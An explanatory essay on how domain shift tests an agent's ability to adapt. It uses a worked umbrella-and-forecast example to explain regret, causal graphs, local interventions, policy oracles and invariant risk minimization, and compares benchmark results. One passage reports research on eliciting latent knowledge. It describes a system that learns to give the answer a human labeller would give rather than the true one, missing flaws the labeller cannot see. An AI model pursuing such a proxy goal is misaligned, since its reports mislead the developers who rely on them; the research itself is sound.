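# Domain shift as a test of an agent's ability to adapt

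## Agents, environments and the two kinds of change

A domain shift changes an agent's environment but not the agent's goal. An agent here is anything that chooses actions to bring about some outcome, such as a person, a firm setting a price or a piece of software. For example, a commuter who moves to a rainier city still wants to stay dry, and a warehouse robot that goes from a dry floor to a wet one still has the same parcels to move. Researchers in machine learning and decision theory test adaptation by changing the environment, keeping the goal fixed and measuring how well the agent does. This tests adaptation only if the agent has to change its behavior to keep doing well.

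Domain shift matters in practice because machine learning engineers routinely train a system on data from one setting and run it in another. It also matters in theory. Richens and Everitt (2024), in *Robust Agents Learn Causal World Models*, proved that, under certain assumptions, an agent that copes with a large enough set of domain shifts must have learned a causal model of its environment, that is, a model of what causes what. Most of the vocabulary below follows theirs, and a small problem about an umbrella introduces it.

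### The umbrella and the three towns

Meteorologists have long used a simple model of what a forecast is worth. Protection costs a fixed amount C each time, and bad weather without protection causes a larger loss L. Carter (1972), in *Weather Forecasts, Users' Economic Expenses and Decision Strategies*, gives the rule that minimizes long-run expense, which is to protect when the probability of bad weather exceeds C/L, and credits it to Thompson and Brier (1955). Suppose carrying an umbrella has a penalty of 2, for the nuisance, and getting wet has a penalty of 10. If the probability of rain is p, leaving the umbrella at home has an average penalty of 10p, while carrying it always has a penalty of 2, so it is better to carry it when the chance of rain is above 0.2.

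Before going out, the person sees a forecast of "rain" or "dry", which is the observation. A *policy* is the rule that maps what an agent observes (and, for agents with a memory, what it remembers) to what it does. Two possible forecasts and two possible actions give four policies: follow the forecast, reverse it, always carry, never carry. The person could also toss a coin to choose between these policies, but the expected loss would be an average of theirs, so it would never be lower than that of the best policy.

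*Utility* measures how good an outcome is for the agent's goal, and here it is the negative of the cost. The *environment distribution* is the set of probabilities of the things the agent does not choose, which here are how often it rains and how often the forecast is right. A *domain* is one particular setting of those probabilities. Each of the three towns in this example is a domain, and the table gives each policy's expected cost per day, with the lowest cost in each town in bold.

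| Town | Chance of rain | Forecast right | Follow forecast | Reverse forecast | Always carry | Never carry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.1 | 80% | **0.72** | 2.28 | 2 | 1 |
| B | 0.6 | 80% | 2.32 | 5.68 | **2** | 6 |
| C | 0.1 | 20% | 2.28 | **0.72** | 2 | 1 |

The 0.72 is the average daily expense in town A for someone who follows the forecast. Over 1,000 days, it rains on 100, and the forecast is right on 80 of those. Of the 900 dry days, the forecast is right on 720 and gives a false alarm on 180. Someone who follows it carries the umbrella on 80 + 180 = 260 days, at a cost of 260 × 2 = 520. They get wet on the 20 rainy days the forecast missed, for a loss of 20 × 10 = 200. The total is 720 over 1,000 days, or 0.72 a day. Carter's expense formula adds the same two parts, the cost times the number of protected days and the loss times the number of bad days without protection,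 and every other entry in the table follows from it.

The same counts show why following the forecast works best in A. Of the 260 days with a forecast of rain, 80 are wet, which is 31% and above the 20% threshold. Of the 740 days with a forecast of "dry", 20 are wet, which is under 3%. In B the corresponding figures are 86% and 27%. Both are above the threshold, so the agent does best to carry the umbrella every day. In C the forecast is wrong so often that it is as informative as A's if the agent reverses it.

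An *optimal policy* is one with the highest expected utility for a given goal in a given domain. *Regret* is how much lower a policy's expected utility is than that of the optimal policy for the same domain. Richens and Everitt write it as δ = E[U under the optimal policy] − E[U under the agent's policy]. Someone who uses A's policy in B has an expected loss of 2.32, when the lowest possible is 2, so the regret is 0.32. The same policy has a regret of 1.56 in C.

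Regret is the gap between an agent's performance and that of the best available policy in the same environment, so it can differ from the drop in performance after a move. When the agent moves to B, its daily loss rises from 0.72 to 2.32, an increase of 1.60. Of that, 1.28 is due to B's wetter climate, and even the best available policy would have incurred it. The remaining 0.32, a fifth of the increase, comes from keeping the old policy.

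### Responding to an observation, and changing the policy

Suppose the person in A carries the umbrella on Monday, after a forecast of rain, and leaves it at home on Tuesday, after a forecast of dry weather. The person's behaviour has changed, but the policy, "follow the forecast", is the same on both days because it already includes an action for each forecast. To find a change of policy, one has to compare actions that follow the same observation. After a forecast of dry weather, the best action is to leave the umbrella at home in A but to take it in B. In C, the best response to either forecast is the opposite of the best response in A.

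A thermostat can respond to changes in temperature without adapting to a change in what its actions do. *Discovering Agents* (Kenton, Kumar and colleagues, 2022) considers a thermostat whose heater has been rewired to cool the room. The thermostat still switches on the "heater" when the room is cold, so its policy is unchanged even though its actions now have the opposite effect. The designers would have built a different thermostat if they had known about the rewiring, so the paper attributes the adaptation to the thermostat and the process that made it together. It treats most reinforcement learning systems, which learn by acting and collecting rewards, in the same way. The training process would have produced a different policy in a different environment, but the finished policy usually doesn't adapt once training stops.

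Kenton and colleagues go further and define an agent as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions influenced the world differently. By this definition, the thermostat on its own is not an agent. The definition seems reasonable, but the looser sense is more convenient for discussing tests, because an agent should be able to fail a test of adaptation.

Their main illustration also distinguishes a one-off event from a change of domain. A mouse sits in the middle of three squares. The cheese is on the right with probability 0.9 and otherwise on the left, and ice makes the mouse slip the wrong way a quarter of the time. Going right gets the cheese on 70% of runs (0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1). If an experimenter moves the cheese to the left on a single run, a mouse that can learn only from earlier runs cannot adjust. This is a one-off event, like a freak storm in A. If the experimenter changes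 the odds for every run, so that the cheese is on the right with probability 0.1, the domain has changed, as it does in a move from A to B. The mouse can learn of this change, and a different policy becomes best.

The timing of the change also matters. Kenton and colleagues distinguish a change that happens before the agent chooses a policy, with the agent aware of it, from one that happens afterwards. Someone who knows about the move to B in advance can decide to carry the umbrella every day, but if the move comes after they have fixed a policy for A, they incur the regret of 0.32.

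Memory makes this distinction somewhat less clear. Suppose a person follows the forecast, but after a fortnight with more than seven wet days carries an umbrella whatever the forecast. This is a single rule, though from outside it looks like a change of policy halfway through. Whether the person has switched policies or responded to a longer observation depends on how much of the past we include in the rule.

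### Changing the goal instead

The person could also stay in A, with the same weather and forecast, while the cost of getting wet rises to 100, perhaps because they have started taking the only copy of a manuscript to work. The threshold C/L then falls from 0.2 to 0.02, which is below the 2.7% chance of rain after a forecast of "dry" in A. Following the forecast now costs 2.52 a day, reversing it costs 9.48, and never carrying costs 10. Always carrying still costs 2, so it is now the best policy.

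This is a *task shift*, a change in the utility while the environment stays the same, and it produces exactly the behaviour that moving to B produced. A neighbour at the window sees a person who used to check the forecast and now takes the umbrella every morning. The arithmetic shows how little the neighbour has to go on. After a forecast of "dry", leaving the umbrella at home costs 0.273 × 10 = 2.73 on average in B, and 0.027 × 100 = 2.70 in A with the manuscript. Expected cost is a probability times a price. A domain shift changes the probability and a task shift changes the price, while the choice shows only whether the product came out above 2. (One can sometimes redescribe a case so that it changes sides, by moving an item from the goal into the environment.)

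Many domain shifts don't require an agent to change its behaviour. For example, a town where it rains on 12% of days and that has the same forecaster as town A is a new domain, but following the forecast is still best there. Richens and Everitt limit their results to tasks where at least one change in the environment distribution changes the optimal policy, a condition they call domain dependence.

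### What changes and what stays: causal graphs

The three towns differ systematically, and a causal graph shows how. It has a node for each variable and an arrow wherever one variable directly influences another. In the umbrella problem, arrows run from rain to the forecast, from rain to the cost, and from carrying the umbrella to the cost. "Rain" here has to mean the approaching weather system that the forecaster's instruments detect, because otherwise the forecast would come before its cause.

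Everitt, Ortega and colleagues (2019), in *Understanding Agent Incentives using Causal Influence Diagrams*, add a way to draw decisions. Each node in their diagrams is a decision, a utility or a chance node, and a dotted arrow into a decision shows what information the agent has when it decides. Here the dotted arrow goes from the forecast to the umbrella. In their own example, a system recommends how many calories a user should eat. The right number depends on the user's physical activity, which the system cannot see, so it relies on a step count. The forecast is a similar proxy, since it does not itself affect whether anyone gets wet and is useful only for the information it gives about rain.

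The forecast's usefulness depends on the domain. Without a forecast, a person in A does best by never carrying an umbrella, for a loss of 1 a day, and the forecast reduces that loss by 0.28. In B the forecast doesn't reduce the loss, because the person carries the umbrella whatever the forecast.

The arrows represent a claim that an outside change to a variable, called an *intervention*, affects the variables downstream of it but not those upstream. *Towards Causal Representation Learning* (Schölkopf, Locatello and colleagues, 2021) gives the example that seeing open umbrellas suggests it is raining, but closing them does not stop the rain. The same is true of the forecast. In A, seeing a forecast of rain raises the chance of rain from 10% to 31%. If a fault jams the display on "rain", the display looks the same as it does on any morning when rain is forecast, but the chance of rain is still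 10%, so the best policy is to ignore the display and never carry an umbrella.

The joint distribution in each town is a product of two factors, P(rain) × P(forecast | rain), and each factor describes one mechanism. Forcing the forecast to show "rain", written do(forecast = rain), removes the second factor and keeps the first. Milder interventions replace a factor with a new one. Moving from A to B changes only P(rain), so a person who makes that move has one number to update. Moving from A to C changes only P(forecast | rain), because the forecast is worse there. Schölkopf and colleagues expect many real changes to be local in this way, so an agent that stores its knowledge of each mechanism separately may need to revise only a few pieces.

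Richens and Everitt build their domain shifts from what they call local interventions, which apply a fixed rule to the value a variable would have had, without using the value of any other variable. Town C is A with the forecast flipped, so that "rain" becomes "dry" and "dry" becomes "rain". Town B is a mixture, in which rain is forced on five days in nine, chosen at random, and A's weather is left alone on the rest. The chance of rain is then 5/9 + 4/9 × 0.1 = 0.6, and the forecast stays right 80% of the time because it still responds to the coming weather. Richens and Everitt mention changes that local interventions do not cover, including adding new variables to the environment and selection effects, as when someone's records cover only the days on which they went out. Their theorems also assume that the agent's decision does not alter the part of the world that then determines its utility,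 which is true of the umbrella decision but not of the mouse, whose choice moves it about the grid.

*A Unified Taxonomy and Evaluation Framework for Distributional Shifts in Reinforcement Learning* (Wibowo, Santos and colleagues, 2026) classifies shifts more finely, by dividing a single step of interaction into five parts: the starting state, how states give rise to observations, how the policy is executed, how actions change the state, and the reward. Under this taxonomy, A to B is a shift in the starting state, A to C is a shift in the observation mechanism, and the manuscript is a shift in the reward. A change counts as a shift only if it alters the process behind one of the parts. For example, obstacles that move one cell at every step under a fixed rule make each scene different from the last without causing a shift, but replacing that rule with random moves would cause one. An agent's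 own learning does not count as a shift either, although it alters the data the agent goes on to collect.

A shift does not always show in the observations. In an example from Wibowo and colleagues, an agent with an accurate camera starts on the left in 70% of its runs and on the right in the rest. After the shift, it starts on the left in only 30% of runs, and the camera swaps the two sides. The camera shows the agent on the left 70% of the time in both cases, so the agent may be unable to notice the shift until it moves and sees itself go the wrong way. The same can happen in the umbrella example. If a town has rain on 90% of days and a forecast that is right 20% of the time, the forecast is "rain" on 26% of days, the same as in town A. A newcomer who studied only the forecasts would keep A's policy and get wet on 72% of days.

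## Adapting as choosing a new policy when told what changed

A newcomer to that last town who knew about both changes, the wetter weather and the worse forecaster, could work out what to do before leaving home. The chance of rain there is 69% after a forecast of "rain" and 97% after a forecast of "dry". Both are far above the 20% threshold, so the best policy is to carry the umbrella every day, at a cost of 2. Keeping A's policy would cost 7.72. On the causal account of adaptation, an agent adapts as this newcomer does, by using its knowledge of how the environment has changed to choose a policy that suits the new conditions.

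### Agents as systems that would have acted differently

Kenton and colleagues start from the philosopher Daniel Dennett's idea that reasons move an agent's actions. A firm sets a price because it expects that price to bring in the most profit, and it would set a different one if it learned that its customers had become more sensitive to price. They contrast this with a rock that happens to be exactly the right size to block a pipe. The rock is optimal for stopping the water, but it would be the same size if the pipe were wider.

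We can't tell the firm from the rock by watching what they do, since both produce the best outcome. An earlier definition by Laurent Orseau and colleagues counts a system as an agent if its behaviour can be described briefly in terms of a goal, but Kenton and colleagues object that this could count the rock as an agent. Their own test is to change how the world works, make sure the system can know about the change, and see whether its policy changes.

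The example of the mouse on the ice has three ordinary variables: the direction the mouse chooses, the square it ends up in and whether it gets the cheese. Kenton and colleagues add a mechanism variable for each, which sets how that variable behaves on every run. The mechanisms are the mouse's decision rule, the chance of slipping and the odds on where the cheese is. The experimenter changes either the chance of slipping or the cheese odds, holds the other fixed and checks whether the decision rule changes. Suppose the ice gets worse, and the mouse slips the wrong way on 75% of runs instead of 25%. The cheese is still on the right on 90% of runs, but choosing left now gets it on 70% of runs and choosing right on 30%. A mouse that knows about the change in the ice will switch to choosing left.

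A change in the decision rule doesn't show that a variable is a decision, because many things without goals also respond to change. A barometer's reading, for example, changes with the weather. So the experimenter also cuts the links from the variable to its consequences. If the mouse lands in a random square whatever it chooses, moving the cheese should no longer affect its rule. If the rule does stop responding, it was responding because of the choice's consequences, and the variable is a decision.

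A similar cut shows what the mouse wants. If the experimenter gives out cheese regardless of where the mouse is, a mouse that wants cheese will stop adjusting to the ice, because it cared about its position only as a way to get the cheese.

The test relies on strong assumptions. Kenton and colleagues assume that an agent chooses an optimal policy after every change of mechanism, and that it always picks the same one when two are equally good. They also assume that the agent knows about the change, which is easy to arrange for people because we can tell them.

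### From a changed policy to a good one

A change of policy shows that a system responds to its environment, but the new policy may be bad. If someone hears about the move from A to B and decides never to carry an umbrella again, their regret in B is 4, compared with 0.32 if they had ignored the news. But someone who moves to the town where it rains on 12% of days has no regret if they keep their old policy.

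Richens and Everitt therefore define an agent as adapting to the extent that it pursues its goal competently, with low regret, in the shifted environment. They note that an agent can do this by applying what it already knows or by training again in the new setting, and they study the first. Their agent gets no practice in the new domain, but it has its knowledge of the environment, a description of the shift, and whatever it normally observes before deciding.

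The setup is a causal influence diagram, the kind of graph used in the umbrella problem. Each chance node has probabilities given its parents, and the utility is a fixed function of its own parents. The decision node has no probabilities until the agent supplies them with its policy π(d | pa_D), the probability of each decision d given the observations pa_D. The diagram and the policy together determine the expected utility. Many problems fit this format. For an image classifier, for instance, the image and its true label are chance nodes, the predicted label is the decision, and the utility is the negative of the error.

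### Why the interventions are local

A domain shift is then an intervention on the chance nodes. The most general kind would let an experimenter replace the probabilities of any variable, and even make it depend on different variables. But if rain already influences the forecast, making the chance of rain depend on the forecast creates a loop, and the diagram no longer defines a distribution. Whether a shift makes sense would then depend on which way the arrows run. Richens and Everitt want to find out what an agent has to know about the arrows, so they can't assume that knowledge when they specify the shifts.

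Local interventions avoid the problem, since each applies a fixed function f to the variable's own value alone. In symbols,

P(v | pa; σ) = Σ P(v′ | pa), summed over every v′ with f(v′) = v,

where σ stands for the shift and pa for the values of the variable's parents. The new probability of a value is the total of the old probabilities of everything that f turns into it. If f is constant, it fixes the variable. If f adds 3, it moves everything up by 3.

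Richens and Everitt also allow mixtures of these, such as the one that turned A into B. Allowing mixtures makes the class very large, because one can fix all the variables at once in any combination, and mixing those combinations can produce any distribution over the existing variables. For example, one could also get town B without using A's weather at all, by forcing rain with a forecast of "rain" on 48% of days, rain with "dry" on 12%, no rain with "rain" on 8% and no rain with "dry" on 32%.

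The table lists the main kinds of change that they include and exclude, with a weather example for each.

| Change | Example | Included? |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing a variable | A display jams on "rain" | Yes |
| Translation | A thermometer reads three degrees too high | Yes |
| Noise | Random errors creep into the thermometer's readings | Yes, as a mixture of translations |
| Masked input | The person has to leave before the forecast comes out | Yes |
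| Changed utility | Getting wet now ruins a manuscript | No |
| New variable | A town has hail, which the diagram leaves out | No |
| Selection bias | Records cover only the days when someone went out | No |

Masking is a slightly odd member of the class, because it removes an arrow into the decision instead of passing a variable through a function. The class excludes selection bias, because representing it takes an extra node for whether a day is recorded and a distribution restricted to the recorded days. Richens and Everitt's claim concerns agents that can cope with at least the shifts in this class, and it doesn't assume that these are the only shifts an agent will meet.

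### The policy oracle

The framework models the agent as a *policy oracle*, a function that takes a shift and returns a policy. For the three towns, an ideal oracle returns "follow the forecast" for A, "always carry" for B and "reverse the forecast" for C. An oracle is δ-optimal if, for every shift in the set under study, the policy it returns has a regret of at most δ in the shifted environment. An agent therefore can't make up for a large regret in one domain by doing very well in the others.

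The definition doesn't specify how the oracle comes up with its policies. It could calculate them from a model, use a lookup table, or use a neural network with the shift as an extra input. Richens and Everitt left this open deliberately so that the definition would cover machine learning methods regardless of how much data from the new domain they give the learner.

An agent that is told what changed can still choose the wrong policy. Suppose someone who knows town A learns that an outside cause will now make it rain on one day in three, chosen at random, with A's usual weather on the other days. The overall chance of rain rises to 40%. If the forecasters' instruments detect this extra rain like any other, the chance of rain after a forecast of "dry" is 14%, and following the forecast is still best. But suppose the person believes that the forecast affects the weather, perhaps because cloud-seeding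 crews plan their flights from it. If so, the extra rain doesn't affect the forecast, the chance of rain after "dry" is 35%, and carrying the umbrella every day is best. The records from A fit both beliefs equally well. If the weather actually affects the forecast, someone who believes the reverse will spend 2 a day when 1.68 was possible.

Richens and Everitt give the example of a doctor who sorts patients by risk, using their signs and medical history. The doctor then moves to a ward where the patients have all had a certain treatment. The doctor knows about the treatment, so this is a known shift. The treatment cures some diseases and has side effects, each with some probability, so in the framework it is a mixture of interventions on variables the doctor can't see. The doctor isn't free to learn about the new ward by making random decisions and seeing which patients get worse.

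Such a doctor has to know how the treatment lowers a fever. If it cures the infection, a normal temperature on the new ward is good news. If it lowers the fever but leaves the infection alone, a normal temperature means very little, and the doctor should give more weight to other signs. The doctor can't tell which is true just from knowing how often fever and infection occurred together on the old ward. Richens and Everitt prove that, under their assumptions, any agent with low regret after every local shift must have the same kind of causal knowledge.

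### A later use of the definition

*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (Friedl, Ward and colleagues, 2026) studies how developers might train an AI system to report honestly what it believes, including about things the developers can't check. It uses the same definition of an agent as a policy oracle, and calls an agent *robustly capable* if its policy is optimal after every shift, which amounts to setting δ to zero. It also allows any replacement of a variable's probabilities that doesn't create a loop, but the theorems it takes from Richens and Everitt keep their original restrictions.

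In the main example, a system answers questions about the weather using a station's report. It then learns that the wind gauge has jammed and now always shows "no wind", but its reward depends on the actual wind, as measured at another station. A robustly capable system stops repeating the gauge's reading and instead answers from how often the wind usually blows, or from the other measurements.

Friedl and colleagues also show how much the definition depends on a stated goal. They describe a system that uses a human engineer's labels to learn to judge whether computer code is correct. If the engineer makes no mistakes during training, "say whether the code is correct" and "say what the engineer would say" reward the same answers. The two goals require different answers when the code contains flaws too subtle for the engineer to find. A system that learned the second goal can then have high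 regret measured against the developers' goal despite having none measured against its own. An agent can therefore do poorly after a domain shift even though it adapted well, because it was pursuing a different goal.

### What if nobody tells the agent?

The wind gauge example assumes that the system already knows about the fault. A single reading of "no wind" would not reveal it, because a working gauge gives the same reading on a calm day. More generally, agents do not automatically receive a description of σ. In Richens and Everitt's framework, the oracle changes its policy with each shift even when the decision node has no arrows into it, meaning that the agent observes nothing. Its knowledge of the shift has to come from outside the diagram. The doctor has colleagues who explain the new ward, but the warehouse robot has to discover the wet floor for itself.

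Richens and Everitt reply that adapting to a known shift is strictly easier than adapting to an unknown one. If an agent can keep its regret low without being told about the shift, it could be given a description, ignore it, and still have the same low regret. This also holds for an agent that guesses what the shift is and acts on the guess. An agent that isn't told about the shift therefore needs at least as much knowledge as one that is.

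This argument is valid, but it applies to agents that succeed without being told what changed, and it is hard for such an agent to exist in the one-shot decisions that the framework describes. Someone who arrives in an unknown town, sees one forecast and decides once can learn about the town only from that forecast. Their policy already specifies what they do after each possible forecast, so however cleverly they reason about the town, they follow the same rule in every town.

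The umbrella example shows how badly any such rule must do. Suppose the forecast is always "dry" in two domains, but it always rains in one and never rains in the other. Leaving the umbrella at home has a regret of 8 in the first domain, and carrying it has a regret of 2 in the second. The person can't tell the domains apart, so they can only hedge by carrying the umbrella with some probability. The worst-case regret is lowest when that probability is 0.8, which gives a regret of 1.6 in both domains. An agent that knows the shift can have zero regret in both. Domain dependence, the assumption that some shift changes the optimal policy, already rules out a fixed policy that is optimal everywhere. So for one-shot decisions with no evidence about the domain, the reply describes what a perfect agent would have to know without being told the shift, and no such agent exists.

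The reply is stronger if the observations reveal the domain. Suppose the person gets off the train and sees a sign naming the town. "Read the sign, then use that town's best policy" is a single rule, and it has no regret in A, B or C. A person who follows it does everything that the agent who is told the domain does, so the reply applies to them in full.

But the sign helps only if the shifts don't change it. The agent observes the sign, so it is a chance variable, and Richens and Everitt's shifts can act on any chance variable. If someone swaps the signs in A and B, a person who trusts them has a regret of 1.28 in A and 0.32 in B. An agent that had to cope with every combination of sign, forecast and weather would have to hedge again. The input σ works like a sign that no shift can change, and an agent that isn't given σ needs an observation that comes close to that.

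A record of past days can serve this purpose. A fortnight should have about eight wet days in B and one or two in A, so someone who has kept count will usually know which of the two they are in. Similarly, if the wind normally blows on half of all days, a working gauge would show ten calm days in a row less than one time in a thousand. Collecting this evidence takes time, and the agent may be using the wrong policy in the meantime.

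The evidence doesn't have to identify the shift itself, and sometimes it can't. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026), which also models shifts as interventions, points out that two different shifts can turn the same old distribution into the same new one. If the chance of rain goes from one half to three quarters, for example, half of the dry days may have turned wet, or a new climate with a 75% chance of rain may have replaced the old one entirely. No amount of data on the weather before and after can distinguish the two. The difference doesn't affect the umbrella decision, because the expected cost of each policy depends only on how often each combination of weather and forecast now occurs. It would matter for predicting the same change's effect on town A, where the first version would raise the chance of rain from 10% to 55% and the second to 75%.

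## Adapting as following one rule that works everywhere

Someone who has to act before getting any evidence about the town can still rely on what the possible towns have in common. Suppose they know they are in A or C but not which. The two towns differ only in how reliable the forecast is, so following or reversing it gives a loss of 0.72 in one town and 2.28 in the other. Never carrying an umbrella gives a loss of 1 in both, because that policy ignores the forecast.

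No policy costs less than 1 in its worse town. Averaged over A and C, never carrying costs 1, following and reversing the forecast each cost 1.5, and always carrying costs 2. Any mixture of the four therefore averages at least 1, so it costs at least 1 in one of the towns.

A person who never carries an umbrella needs no description of the shift and no record of past days, and isn't affected if the forecaster suddenly gets worse. But they also ignore the forecast, which someone who knew the town could use to bring the cost down to 0.72. Many machine learning researchers approach domain shift this way. They look for a rule that uses only relationships that hold in every domain, and then do not change it.

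### Why rely on what stays the same?

Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, imagine a neural network that learns to tell cows from camels. In its training photographs, most cows stand in green pastures and most camels in deserts, so the network can do well by classifying green landscapes as cows. It then fails on a cow on a beach. The landscape is an unstable cue, like the forecast, and the animal's shape is a stable one. Photographs from two countries, with 80% of cows on grass in one and 90% in the other, would help to tell the stable cue from the unstable one. But researchers usually shuffle all their data together, which destroys this information.

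*Against All Likelihood* (Lopez-Paz, 2026) broadens the argument, drawing on the philosopher Robert Nozick's view that objective facts are those that stay the same under all admissible changes of perspective. If a language model's training text repeated often enough that Berlin is the capital of France, the model would output "Berlin". A person would reject the claim because newspapers, encyclopedias and teachers all contradict it. A rough rule that holds widely can also be more useful than a detailed one that holds in a single place. For example, Lopez-Paz points out that most cyclists can't draw a bicycle accurately but can predict how one behaves at different speeds and in different weather.

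I think this is a good argument about which relationships to trust in an unfamiliar domain. It doesn't show that the others are useless, because the forecast in A is informative as long as the person stays in A.

A rule that works everywhere is also useful in practice, because engineers may be unable to adapt a system once it is in use. *Domain Generalization for Smartphone-Based Human Activity Recognition* (Napoli and Borin, 2026) gives medical imaging at a new hospital as one example. The system has to work there from the first day with what it learned elsewhere.

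### Domain generalization and the worst case

In *domain generalization*, a system learns from labelled data from several domains and must then perform well in a new one, with no data from the new domain during training. For instance, it might learn to recognize dogs in cartoons, sketches and paintings, then be tested on photographs. *In Search of Lost Domain Generalization* (Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, 2020) contrasts this with domain adaptation, in which the learner also gets unlabelled examples from the new domain. Domain generalization is possible only if the domains share some structure, and it usually produces a fixed policy whose actions are predictions.

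Arjovsky and colleagues write the goal as finding the predictor f with the smallest value of

R_worst(f) = max R_e(f), taken over every domain e in E_all.

Here R_e(f) is the average loss of predictor f in domain e, which corresponds to cost in the umbrella problem, and E_all is the set of all domains the predictor might encounter. The goal is to choose the predictor with the lowest average loss in its worst domain.

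If only A and C are possible, minimizing the worst-case cost means never carrying the umbrella. If B is also possible, it means always carrying it, because no policy costs less than 2 in B and always carrying costs 2 everywhere. Including B, the wettest town, therefore adds 1.28 a day to the cost in A and C. Subtracting a baseline from the cost in each town can soften this effect. If the baseline is the lowest possible cost in that town, the agent minimizes its worst-case regret. The best policy is then to ignore the forecast and carry the umbrella on a random 74% of days, which has a regret of about 1.02 in each town.

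Nobody has data from every domain in E_all. A common substitute, group distributionally robust optimization, minimizes the worst loss among the training domains. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) notes that this prevents good results on a large or easy group from hiding failures in a small one. But Arjovsky and colleagues prove that, under some technical conditions, its solutions are also stationary points of a weighted sum of the training losses. If the same unstable cue helps prediction in every training domain, changing the weights won't stop the model from relying on it.

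Suppose the training towns are A and a new town D, which has A's weather but a forecast that is right 90% of the time. Following the forecast is best in both, so it is best for any weighting of the two. Someone who learned this rule and moved to C would pay 2.28 a day.

### Invariant risk minimization

Arjovsky and colleagues propose *invariant risk minimization*, or IRM, which can reject a cue before it has failed. They split the predictor into two parts. A representation Φ turns the raw input into features, and a classifier w turns the features into a prediction. IRM then solves

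minimize Σ R_e(w∘Φ) over Φ and w, where the sum runs over the training domains,

subject to: w minimizes R_e(w̄∘Φ) over all classifiers w̄, in every training domain e.

The first line rewards accurate predictions. The constraint requires features on which a single classifier is the best possible one in every training domain, so training a separate classifier on those features for each domain would not improve the predictions.

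In the umbrella problem, Φ can either keep the forecast or discard it. Suppose the training towns are A and C. If Φ keeps the forecast, the best rule in A is to follow it and the best rule in C is to do the opposite, so no single rule is best in both. If Φ discards the forecast, the best remaining rule in both towns is never to carry an umbrella, so that rule is the solution.

With A and D as the training towns, whether the forecast passes the test depends on what w predicts. If w outputs an action, the forecast passes, because following it is best in both towns. But if w outputs the probability of rain, the forecast fails, because the chance of rain after a forecast of "rain" is 31% in A and 50% in D. Only "10% every day" is correct in both. Arjovsky and colleagues mainly consider losses such as squared error, which reward accurate probabilities, so this stricter version of the test applies.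 Lopez-Paz writes it as Y ⊥ E | Φ(X), which means that once one knows the features Φ(X), the domain E gives no further information about the target Y.

The constrained problem is hard to solve, because checking each constraint is an optimization problem of its own. The version that researchers actually run, called IRMv1, replaces the constraint with a penalty:

minimize Σ [ R_e(Φ) + λ · (slope of R_e(w·Φ) with respect to w, at w = 1)² ] over Φ.

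Here Φ makes the predictions and w is a number that multiplies them. If scaling the predictions slightly up or down would reduce the loss in some domain, the slope of that domain's loss with respect to w isn't zero, and the penalty is positive. λ sets how much accuracy on the training data to give up for invariance.

A numerical example from the same paper shows how much accuracy an invariant rule can lose. A variable X₁ causes Y, which equals X₁ plus noise of variance σ², and Y causes X₂, which equals Y plus noise of variance 1. The best linear prediction of Y puts weights of 1/11 on X₁ and 10/11 on X₂ when σ² is 10, and 1/21 and 20/21 when σ² is 20. The best prediction from X₁ alone has a weight of 1 in every domain, so it is the invariant rule. At σ² = 10, its mean squared error is 10, compared with 0.91 for the rule that uses both variables. But if σ² then drops to 0.1, the invariant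 rule's error falls to 0.1, while the weights for σ² = 10 give an error of 0.83. If an outside cause fixes X₂ at a million, those weights give predictions that are wrong by about 900,000.

The invariant rule here uses only the cause of Y. Arjovsky and colleagues state more generally that a predictor is invariant across all the shifts they allow exactly when it uses only the direct causes of the target, which is also exactly when it has the lowest worst-case loss. They also prove that, in a linear setting, a predictor that is invariant across the training domains is invariant across all domains if the training domains are numerous and different enough. They could not prove a similar result for nonlinear problems.

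The shifts they allow don't change the target's average value given its causes. If the target is rain, B breaks this condition, because the chance of rain goes from 10% to 60%. No representation works when A and B are the training towns. If Φ keeps the forecast, the chance of rain after a forecast of "rain" is 31% in A and 86% in B, and if Φ discards it, the chances are 10% and 60%. Someone who had learned from A and C never to carry would incur a loss of 6 a day in B. Richens and Everitt's local interventions include this shift, so their agents have to handle changes that an invariant predictor of rain can't.

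IRM also needs the unstable cues to vary during training, an assumption that *Disentangling Spurious Correlations* (2026) states explicitly. If both training towns had the same weather and forecasters who were right 80% of the time, the forecast would look stable.

### How have invariance methods fared against ordinary training?

Ordinary training, or *empirical risk minimization*, pools the data from all the domains and minimizes the average loss. Arjovsky and colleagues compared it with IRM on Colored MNIST, a set of handwritten digits that they colored red or green. The task is to classify each digit as low (0 to 4) or high (5 to 9), with a quarter of the labels flipped at random. The color matches the label 80% of the time in one training domain and 90% in the other, but only 10% in the test domain. Ordinary training reached 87.4% accuracy in training and 17.1% in the test. IRM reached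 70.8% and 66.9%, close to the 75% that the best invariant rule could achieve.

This is a large gain, but someone who knew the color had reversed could have reached 90% by predicting the opposite of what the color indicated, as with the forecast in C.

Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz built DomainBed, a standard set of tests, and trained 45,900 networks to compare nine methods on seven image datasets. They gave every method the same architecture and the same amount of tuning. When they chose the settings without using the test domain, no method beat ordinary training by more than one point on average.

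More recent comparisons of IRM have used PACS, which consists of photographs, art, cartoons and sketches. *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts* (2026) holds out each of the four styles in turn. *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning* (2026) fine-tunes the whole network and compares methods on held-out photographs. The table gives accuracy on the held-out styles.

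| Comparison | Ordinary training | IRM |
|---|---|---|
| Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz, all seven datasets | 67.0% | 66.0% |
| The same, Colored MNIST only | 52.0% | 51.8% |
| The same, Colored MNIST, settings chosen with test-domain data | 58.5% | 70.2% |
| *Learning Subset-Shared Invariances for Domain Generalization with Mixture-of-Experts*, PACS | 83.8% | 81.1% |
| *Structure-agnostic Causal Representation Learning*, PACS photographs | 95.1% | 95.2% |

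The Colored MNIST rows average over all three domains, each held out in turn, so they aren't directly comparable with the 66.9%. But they suggest that choosing settings such as λ is part of the problem. IRM was ahead when the researchers could use test-domain data to choose them, and it lost that advantage when they couldn't. This makes sense, because using color improves accuracy in the training domains.

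The other datasets may also suit the method poorly. Gulrajani and Lopez-Paz note that, outside Colored MNIST, a change of domain alters how the images look but probably not how they should be labeled (covariate shift). Arjovsky and colleagues had expected ordinary training to do well in such cases. Lopez-Paz accepts that the evidence for IRM's superiority was limited. He blames the difficulty of the optimization and the small amount of information in a label, which is too little to identify the mechanism behind it.

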